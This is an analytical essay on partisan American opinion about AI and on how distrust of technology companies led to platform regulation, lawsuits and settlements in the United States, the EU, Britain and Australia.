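Republicans' concern about AI fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2026, while Democrats' rose by 10. Trump returned to the presidency during that period, and his administration promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which uses daily polling, found that starting in December 2024, the month after his election, average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The study suggests that support for a powerful technology may depend on whether a person's party holds power.

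Opinion of AI companies has also diverged by party. The Washington Times reports an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about equally favourably in 2024, but Democrats viewed them far less favourably by 2026. This could be a response to what party leaders say about AI, but Democrats may also have noticed for themselves how close the companies had become to the administration.

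Trust in government regulation of AI also seems to depend on who governs. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that Democrats still doubted the government more than Republicans did in February 2026.

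But Republican voters have not adopted their leaders' opposition to regulation. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opposed regulating AI on the grounds that rules would slow America down. The University of Maryland (2025) gave people that argument and found that majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier) reports a later poll in which 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wanted strict government regulation.

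One reason may be that Republican leaders disagree among themselves. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes significant differences between the federal proposals, which include a large bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and a framework that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican close to the industry, was discussing with the White House. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democrats in both 2022 and 2023, but that most Republican officials supported it by 2023. A Republican voter who wants rules for AI can therefore find Republican politicians who agree.

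### Warnings from inside the AI industry

Social media's best-known insider critics had mostly left their companies, but some of the starkest warnings about AI come from people who run AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

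Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with the support of the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, but opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. In Zaller's terms, Sacks gave Republicans a reason to reject a message that had no party label.

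The public was already worried before the latest warnings. In June 2026, before the staff letter, Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. In the late 2025 poll in the Cobb County Courier, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in October, a few weeks after Amodei's call. Without an earlier result for the same question, we can't tell whether he changed anyone's mind. The 2023 warnings could have had a larger effect, since Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT also became famous in those years.

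AI experts are much more optimistic than the public. When Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 of them in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. So the public has not adopted the average expert's view. People may hear more from the experts who are worried, or they may discount the optimists because many work for the industry.

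That suspicion has some basis. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, had taken money from large technology companies every year. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to such a company. The paper does not claim that the companies intended to influence academics, and such ties are hard to avoid in a field where the companies employ so many of the researchers.

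The industry also spends money on politicians. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments that favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Campaign money can affect which candidates win and what they say about AI, but it is unlikely to move the whole public in one direction because the companies are paying for opposing messages.

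### Experiments on AI opinion

A direct test of party cues on AI would tell a random half of respondents which rules their party's leaders support, then compare the two halves' answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), one of the closest studies, instead told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents, but support for restricting AI rose. People seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians.

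*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages with no party label on 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects became more optimistic about them and less supportive of regulation. Arguments had an effect here, whereas the extra arguments in Broockman and Butler's longer letters had none. But participants in a survey experiment have to look at the message, unlike voters who receive a letter.

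*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed people in the United States and Germany about moderating AI systems' output. Supporters of the Democratic Party and the German Green Party favoured moderation most, in line with what those parties' leaders say. The study presents this as evidence that leaders help to shape opinion, but the correlation could also arise because people who already favoured moderation chose those parties.

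### Data centres and opposition from below

The clearest case of politicians following the public on AI is the opposition to data centres. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, who told The New York Times that the opposition was "a bottom up, organic movement". Alexander's state representative likewise told him that angry residents had brought the subject to her. Both women work in politics and have reason to present their side's campaigns as popular demand, but the behaviour of candidates in both parties supports their accounts.

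In August 2026, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on building data centres. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, ran an advertisement calling his Republican opponent the "number one fan of data centers", and she attacked him over "data centers in our backyards". Trump defended the building programme that month, but a poll by the news site Heatmap found that more Republicans now opposed nearby data centres than supported them. On this issue, many Republican voters have moved away from their party's leader.

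These voters are not necessarily turning against AI, though. When a Fox News poll asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, they cited energy and water most often, and dislike of AI far less often.

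## What regulation followed in the United States

Since the techlash began, Congress has passed no general law on online privacy, platform competition or children's use of social media. Its three best-known laws on platforms cover only sex trafficking, TikTok's Chinese ownership, and intimate images posted without consent. The companies faced larger consequences from California, regulators enforcing older laws, and juries.

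| Trigger | First proposal or case | Result | Time from trigger to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate report on the classified advertising site Backpage, January 2017 | Senate bill, August 2017 | FOSTA, April 2018 | 15 months |
| Russian advertisements on Facebook, September 2017 | Honest Ads Act, October 2017 | Never became law | – |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Ballot initiative, filed September 2017 | California privacy act, June 2018 | 3 months |
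| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, March 2018 | $5 billion penalty, July 2019 | 16 months |
| Trump's first order against TikTok, August 2020 | House bill, March 2024 | Law forcing a sale or ban, April 2024 | 44 months |
| Facebook documents, September 2021 | Kids Online Safety Act, February 2022 | Two rival versions in Congress by August 2026 | – |
| Facebook documents, September 2021 | Lawsuit by dozens of states, October 2023 | Settlement with Meta, August 2026 | 59 months |
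| Fake nude images of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | Senate bill, June 2024 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |

Choosing the trigger takes some judgement, so these lags are rough. California's three months is the most misleading figure, because most of the work on that law came before the scandal.

### California's privacy act

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, took up privacy after an engineer told him that Americans would be alarmed to learn how much Google knew about them, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. Mactaggart (2019) says in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* that he began his research in January 2016. He drafted a ballot initiative, which lets Californians pass a law by direct vote, and filed it in September 2017. It would have let people find out what companies had collected about them and stop its sale, and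 held companies responsible for careless security. He began gathering signatures in January 2018, two months before the Cambridge Analytica reports.

In 2017 the California legislature let a privacy bill stall under pressure from technology companies. When Mactaggart's initiative appeared, Facebook, Google, Verizon, Comcast and AT&T each gave $200,000 to defeat it, as the law firm Dorsey's *CA Enacts Comprehensive Digital Privacy Law* (2018) reports.

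The Cambridge Analytica scandal weakened this opposition. Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the initiative in April 2018, while Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress. Legislators could also cite the scandal in support of the law. Senator Bob Hertzberg, who helped write the compromise bill, said in IVN's *California Wave* that it covered issues related to Cambridge Analytica. The act's findings, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), mention the firm.

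The scandal's effect on public support is less clear. The initiative was polling at around 80%, but there is no comparable poll from before March. The consumer group CALPIRG credited both the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax and Cambridge Analytica with making people aware of the problem. Mactaggart testified that careless handling of sensitive data angered Californians most.

The legislature moved quickly because of a deadline in election law. Mactaggart had collected 629,000 signatures, far more than the 366,000 he needed, and 28 June was the last day he could withdraw the measure. Legislators announced their alternative on Thursday 21 June. The initiative qualified for the ballot the following Monday, and the bill passed a committee a day later (Sumagaysay, *Privacy in California*, 2018). On 28 June the Assembly passed it 73 to 0 and the Senate 36 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*, 2018),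 and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

Businesses preferred the bill to the initiative, though they disliked both. *California Enacts Law Protecting Consumer Privacy* (Media Alliance, 2018) explains that once voters approve an initiative, only another initiative or a supermajority of both chambers can change it. The bill was easier to amend, and it limited people's ability to sue. *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (McMeley and Mushahwar, 2018) quotes a description of the decision as a "Hobbesian" choice, presumably meaning a Hobson's choice. The unanimous votes are therefore poor evidence that legislators were enthusiastic about privacy.

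Some campaigners thought Mactaggart had settled for too little. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the act lacked the protections the public had demanded, according to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018). Mactaggart called the act a "great baseline," according to Ballotpedia's report on his second initiative, which voters passed in November 2020 with 56% of the vote.

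The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of sudden legislation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone is asking for them. Elections and the national mood change what politicians are willing to do. A *policy window* opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. Kingdon called people who spend their own time and money preparing a proposal for such a moment *policy entrepreneurs*.

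Mactaggart fits that description well, as he had a finished text when the scandal broke. But the deadline that forced the decision was already set in February 2018, and with enough signatures he could probably have made the legislature decide that June without any scandal. Cambridge Analytica probably affected the strength of the opposition and the terms of the bargain more than the timing.

Kingdon's theory is also easy to fit to any law after it has passed. The Honest Ads Act is a harder test because the ingredients seemed to be present and the bill still failed. Two Democratic senators and the Republican John McCain proposed it in October 2017 to make platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements and whom the advertisements targeted. In *A big week for tech blowback* (2017), Nieman Lab expected the companies to lobby to water it down. Facebook and Twitter endorsed the bill the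 following April, but it never became law, despite a fresh scandal, a ready proposal and sponsors from both parties.

### Three narrow federal laws

FOSTA, the first of the federal laws, owed little to the techlash. It narrowed the legal protection that Section 230 of a 1996 law gives websites for what their users post, letting prosecutors and victims pursue sites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking. Its main target was Backpage. The House passed it by 388 to 25 in February 2018, before Cambridge Analytica was in the news, and Trump signed it in April. The largest companies' trade association had dropped its opposition after legislators narrowed the text. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once.

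The TikTok law of April 2024 required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or lose access to US app stores. Congress acted on fears of Chinese spying and propaganda. Pew Research Center found that public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn and 32% in summer 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026.

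The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them were among those who campaigned for it. Meta and other large platforms supported it, but civil liberties groups warned that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe.

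None of these laws affected the main business of the American companies. Meta and Google could tolerate FOSTA and the Take It Down Act, and they stood to gain if TikTok were banned.

### Older laws, fines and antitrust suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish Facebook over Cambridge Analytica without a new law because the company was already under a 2012 order not to mislead users about privacy. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to set up a privacy committee on its board. The commissioners approved the deal three to two along party lines. The two Democrats objected that it left the company's data collection largely alone and did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible.

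Antitrust cases took much longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally protected a monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and stop making exclusive distribution deals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In a separate case, another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for advertising technology.

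The FTC sued in December 2020 to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, and lost in November 2025 because the court counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. The delay hurt the government's case, since TikTok was a much smaller competitor when the FTC sued than when the judge ruled. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 and the Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, so administrations of both parties have brought antitrust cases against large technology companies, but public anger has little influence on how a judge defines a market.

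### State age limits

States began regulating children's accounts after the Facebook documents appeared. Utah passed the first law requiring parental consent in March 2023, and Florida banned accounts for children under 14 a year later. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 81% of adults favoured requiring parental consent for minors' accounts and 71% favoured requiring proof of age.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged these laws as violations of free speech. Judges blocked Utah's revised law and struck down Arkansas's and Ohio's. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. That November, an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban.

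### The trials over harm to young users

Lawsuits have forced larger changes on the companies than any of these statutes. More than 3,000 claims are grouped in a California state proceeding, and more than 3,000 others in a federal one. The judges chose a few as *bellwethers*, test cases whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes what happened to those test cases.

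The first bellwether case to reach a jury ended in March 2026 with a Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

Since then the companies have mostly settled to avoid jury trials. The first school district chosen as a federal test case settled in May (Daily Journal, *States' social media addiction case against Meta set for Oakland trial*, 2026). In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta after the other three companies settled with him. The next Los Angeles trial was on behalf of two teenagers called Kadence and Shawna, but Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. The terms are confidential.

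The largest settlement ended the states' trial of Meta in Oakland. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion, and another $5 billion if its rivals adopt similar protections (Deese, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026)). Reports give different numbers of states because 29 had sued together in federal court, while others, such as Tennessee, had their own cases or joined only the settlement. Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)). The federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states the day it was announced, after questioning the lawyers about its details (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

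The terms resemble a children's safety law written for one company. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
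- Meta must hide the number of likes from minors and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

New Mexico, which had already won its own verdict, stayed out of the deal. In early August, the judge in its case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit minors to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million.

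Public distrust probably influenced these results more directly than it has influenced Congress, because legislators can ignore a view that voters hold weakly, while a company's lawyers have to consider what jurors will think of the company. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, since it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular child, but that they "aren't sympathetic defendants right now." He said they are settling even cases they might win.

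Settlements set no precedent, though, and they bind only the companies that sign. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, points out that when a bellwether case settles, nobody learns from it what the other claims are worth. Carolina Rossini of the University of Massachusetts warned against confusing a run of settlements with regulatory reform.

### Why broad distrust produced little federal law

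One reason is that people who agreed about the problem disagreed about the remedy. In December 2019, Gallup and Knight Foundation found that 77% of Americans thought the companies were too powerful, but the public was evenly split on breaking them up, which 60% of Democrats and only 39% of Republicans supported. Support was also higher among people who were very concerned about the companies' size and power (67%) than among the somewhat concerned (39%), but only half the public was very concerned.

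Republican politicians mainly wanted platforms to delete less content, while Democrats wanted them to delete more. Among the public, most Republicans (64%) preferred that companies make their own rules on content, and a small majority of Democrats (54%) preferred that the government set limits. After the platforms suspended Trump in January 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that year to stop platforms from removing politicians or political views. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024, but a majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, reasoning that also limits what Congress can do.

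Congress failed to pass a national privacy law even though voters largely agreed on the issue. Majorities in both parties (82% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans) wanted the government to play a major role in protecting privacy, and only 5% of Americans thought companies should be allowed to sell their information to third parties. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 to 2. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it would override her state's stronger protections, and members disagreed about when people should be able to sue. The full House never voted on the bill, and House leaders abandoned another attempt in 2024. California's privacy law made a national one harder to pass, since any federal bill had to weaken the state's law or leave companies with rules that varied by state.

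Congress has come closer to passing a law on children's online safety. The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a *duty of care*, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent their design from harming minors. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not take it up. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version, but the two chambers still had to resolve their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

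The companies have worked hard to influence such details. Zuckerberg attended a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in March 2026, the month of the two verdicts (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the privacy law that Virginia passed that year. Spending doesn't guarantee success, since ByteDance also lobbied heavily and lost. Lobbying probably works best when legislators expect no punishment for doing nothing. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper similarly found in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses in general usually get their way on issues that voters don't follow. Low voter attention would help explain why 77% agreement on the companies' power produced so little.

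Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that platforms draw unusual political strength from the consumers who rely on them every day. Politicians hesitate to regulate a service that millions of voters find cheap and convenient, even if those voters never speak up for it. This protection weakens when people start to think about a company as citizens instead of as customers, as they may after a privacy scandal or interference in an election.

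Some episodes fit the argument closely. In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the number of Uber cars, and Uber added a feature to its app showing customers how long they would wait under his plan. The city backed down but imposed a cap three years later.

TikTok is a difficult case for the theory. About 170 million Americans used the app, and in March 2024 the company urged users to call Congress. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, and a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 to 0. Some members took the calls as proof of the influence they feared. Users' attachment may protect a company less well when legislators can present it as a threat to national security.

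Another objection is that continued use may not be attachment. If Facebook's angry users had nowhere else to go, as the FTC argued, they might welcome regulation. California's initiative was popular with people who used Google and Facebook every day, probably because it promised them more control with no obvious drawback. Gallup and Knight Foundation found that 66% were willing to let companies use their data to improve a site or app, but almost nobody wanted them to sell it. Consumers seem more protective of the service they use than of the business practices behind it, so a proposal that leaves the service intact is more likely to win public support than one that would break up the company.

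## What regulation followed in Europe, Britain and Australia

Between 2016 and 2024 the European Union, Britain and Australia passed broad laws of a kind that Congress has only debated. Public anger prompted two of the six main laws, Germany's rules on hate speech and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s. It also stopped companies from weakening the EU's data protection law and helped Britain's online safety bill survive under four prime ministers. Officials frustrated by slow cases and conflicting national rules did more than public anger to bring about the EU's two laws on large platforms.

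| Law | Trigger | Proposed | Passed | Main duties applied | Trigger to duties | First fine on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Snowden, June 2013 | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 4.9 years | Google, January 2019 |
| German hate speech law (NetzDG) | Posts about refugees, autumn 2015 | March 2017 | June 2017 | January 2018 | 2.3 years | Facebook, July 2019 |
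| EU Digital Services Act | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 | 5.4 years | X, December 2025 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Google antitrust fine, June 2017 | December 2020 | September 2022 | March 2024 | 6.7 years | Apple and Meta, April 2025 |
| British Online Safety Act | Molly Russell's story, January 2019 | October 2017 (consultation) | October 2023 | July 2025 (children) | 6.5 years | 4chan, October 2025 |
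| Australian under-16 ban | *The Anxious Generation*, March 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 | 1.7 years | None by October 2026 |

The choice of trigger is a judgement here too, and it is shakiest for the two EU platform laws, which had no single cause.

### The data protection law that Snowden changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and lets national regulators fine those that don't. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it 17 months before Edward Snowden's disclosures. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, trace the draft to existing data protection institutions, which had strengthened privacy advocates inside the Commission.

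By the spring of 2013, companies were weakening the draft General Data Protection Regulation. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) reports that Facebook's lobbying team included a German politician who had spent 15 years in the European Parliament. The American ambassador to the EU warned that the law would slow trade. The lead committee had received more than 3,000 amendments, and Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, feared that Parliament would weaken the existing law. On 6 June the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, could promise only that protection would not fall below the 1995 level. The first article about the PRISM surveillance programme appeared within a day.

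Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that Edward Snowden's disclosures tripled their number. Technology companies now looked like partners in American spying, and their alliance with the US government became a liability. Conservative members of the European Parliament who had sympathised with business asked for a clause against foreign surveillance. Albrecht said that, to everyone's surprise, the parties agreed in two hours to amendments that made the data protection bill stricter. In March 2014, 621 members voted for the amended bill and about ten against. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, Parliament asked for 5%, and the final law allows 4%.

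Rossi's account builds on Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) argues that public attention weakens foreign firms in particular. But newspaper counts measure editors' attention rather than voters' priorities, and nobody can observe what law Europe would have passed without Snowden. Janciute's doctoral thesis on the GDPR finds that the final text strengthened users' rights less than its drafters first intended. Rossi's and Janciute's accounts could both be true, since national governments still had to agree after Parliament voted.

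Snowden did much less to speed up the law. DW's *Vote on privacy package* reported that by the time of the March 2014 vote, the momentum was already fading and the crisis in Ukraine was filling the front pages. Adoption took another two years.

American polls show no lasting loss of trust in the companies after Snowden, but his disclosures reshaped European law because legislators were already considering a bill. The Cambridge Analytica scandal only coincided with the GDPR, since legislators had set its May 2018 start date two years earlier. The new penalties did not apply to the scandal, so Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed.

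### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's law came directly from a backlash that was more about hatred than technology. Hundreds of thousands of refugees arrived in 2015, and abusive posts about them spread on Facebook. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, first tried persuasion, and that December Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most reports of illegal posts within a day. A test in early 2017 found that Facebook had deleted 39% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, and Twitter 1%.

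Maas then introduced the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. It gave large platforms 24 hours to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts and about a week for harder cases, with fines of up to €50 million. Parliament passed it within about three months. The governing parties held roughly four fifths of the seats and wanted to finish before the September election. The law was also simple to draft, because it only set deadlines for removing what the criminal code already banned.

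Facebook's €2 million fine under Germany's NetzDG law was for undercounting complaints in a published report, not for leaving posts up. Critics had expected platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe, but it is hard for outsiders to measure whether they did. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful after the law, and that attacks on refugees fell slightly in places where more people followed the far right on Facebook. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

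### The EU's two platform laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as harm to children. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can't avoid them. For example, gatekeepers can't rank their own products above competitors'.

The DMA grew out of antitrust enforcement. The Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and was still defending the decision in court in 2024. Officials wanted rules that applied in advance. The motive for the DSA was similarly bureaucratic, since laws like NetzDG could have left platforms with different rules in each country.

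The techlash made both laws easier to pass and probably changed the DSA in minor ways. Frances Haugen testified to the European Parliament in November 2021, almost a year after the Commission proposed the DSA, and the final text banned advertising that targets children by profiling them. Parliamentary committees had already been discussing limits on such advertising, so it is unclear how much she influenced the ban.

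The two laws took about two years from proposal to adoption, half as long as the GDPR. Most parties supported them, and few European jobs were at stake. Five of the first six gatekeepers that the Commission named were American, and the other was Chinese.

### Britain and Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. The government had opened its first consultation on what became the Online Safety Act a month before she died. Few people knew of her until January 2019, when her father, Ian Russell, told her story to the BBC. That April, the government proposed a legal duty of care for platforms.

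Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm about two weeks after that interview, but the Act's duties to protect children did not apply until six and a half years after it. Changes of prime minister interrupted the bill, and legislators fought over encryption and how far the state should push platforms to remove lawful posts. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". Two months later ministers dropped the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, and kept those for children. Her case therefore seems to have affected which duties survived.

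Ofcom, the existing broadcasting regulator, did not finish writing the detailed codes under the Online Safety Act until 2025. Its first fines, late that year, went to the message board 4chan and to smaller sites, not to the large platforms. In June 2026, less than a year after the Act's duties to protect children began, the government announced a plan to ban under-16s from social media, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026).

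### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia moved faster than Europe or Britain. Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, argues that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. Newspapers and parents' groups campaigned for an age limit for social media, and both main parties supported one. Parliament passed the law in November, about a week after the government introduced it, and a Senate committee gave the public roughly a day to comment. A YouGov poll that month found 77% in favour.

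Several things made Australia's under-16 social media ban possible. Australia has no large social media company of its own, and it has had an online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, since 2015. An age limit is also easy to understand, and the government compared it to the minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Parliament also put off the hard question of how platforms should keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law only requires them to take "reasonable steps", with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

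The first figures came from eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), which reports removals from the first half of December alone. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused. Surveys of children are a better guide than these counts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey from just before the ban with a follow-up of about 1,000 parents and children three months after it.

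| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
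| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat supportive of the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Account ownership among children fell by about a fifth, but their use of social media barely fell. Beliefs about what other children do changed more than children's own behaviour. This change still has some value if parents gave in mainly because everyone else had, which was a large part of Haidt's argument for a common age limit. The rise in unaware parents is a drawback, since children may now be hiding what they do.

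Half of the children who still had accounts said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that it had guessed their age wrongly. Few had needed technical tricks to keep their accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that a separate study of 408 adolescents in the *British Medical Journal* found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. The older teenagers are a rough comparison group, so the ban may have reduced use by a little more than the small drop suggests, but the sample is small and three months is early to judge.

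Australia's social media age ban passed quickly because its legal test was vague, but that vagueness has slowed enforcement. In March 2026, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty, eSafety has to prove in court which steps were available to each company, what they would have cost and which ones it took. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give the regulator more power to demand documents (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October Australia was reportedly preparing to sue (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026).

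Other governments acted before the results were known. Indonesia had announced before the ban began that it would follow Australia, and the United Arab Emirates banned social media for under-15s in June 2026, according to *UAE bans social media for under-15s* (Tusing, 2026). *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) counts more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions but only seven that have put bans into effect. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply with its identity checks. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Some governments on its list, such as China's, restrict the internet for reasons that have little to do with a techlash.

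### European fines and American pressure

European regulators have imposed billions of euros in fines under the GDPR. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could reach it, so Snowden's disclosures were still shaping enforcement ten years later. Ireland's regulator supervises most of the American giants because their European headquarters are there, and other countries' regulators often complained that it was too slow or too lenient. An industry can weaken enforcement in the country where it is based, even when it can't stop the law.

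Enforcement of the DSA has also been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued a preliminary finding on scam advertisements in December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. An earlier preliminary finding, in July, concerned addictive design (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

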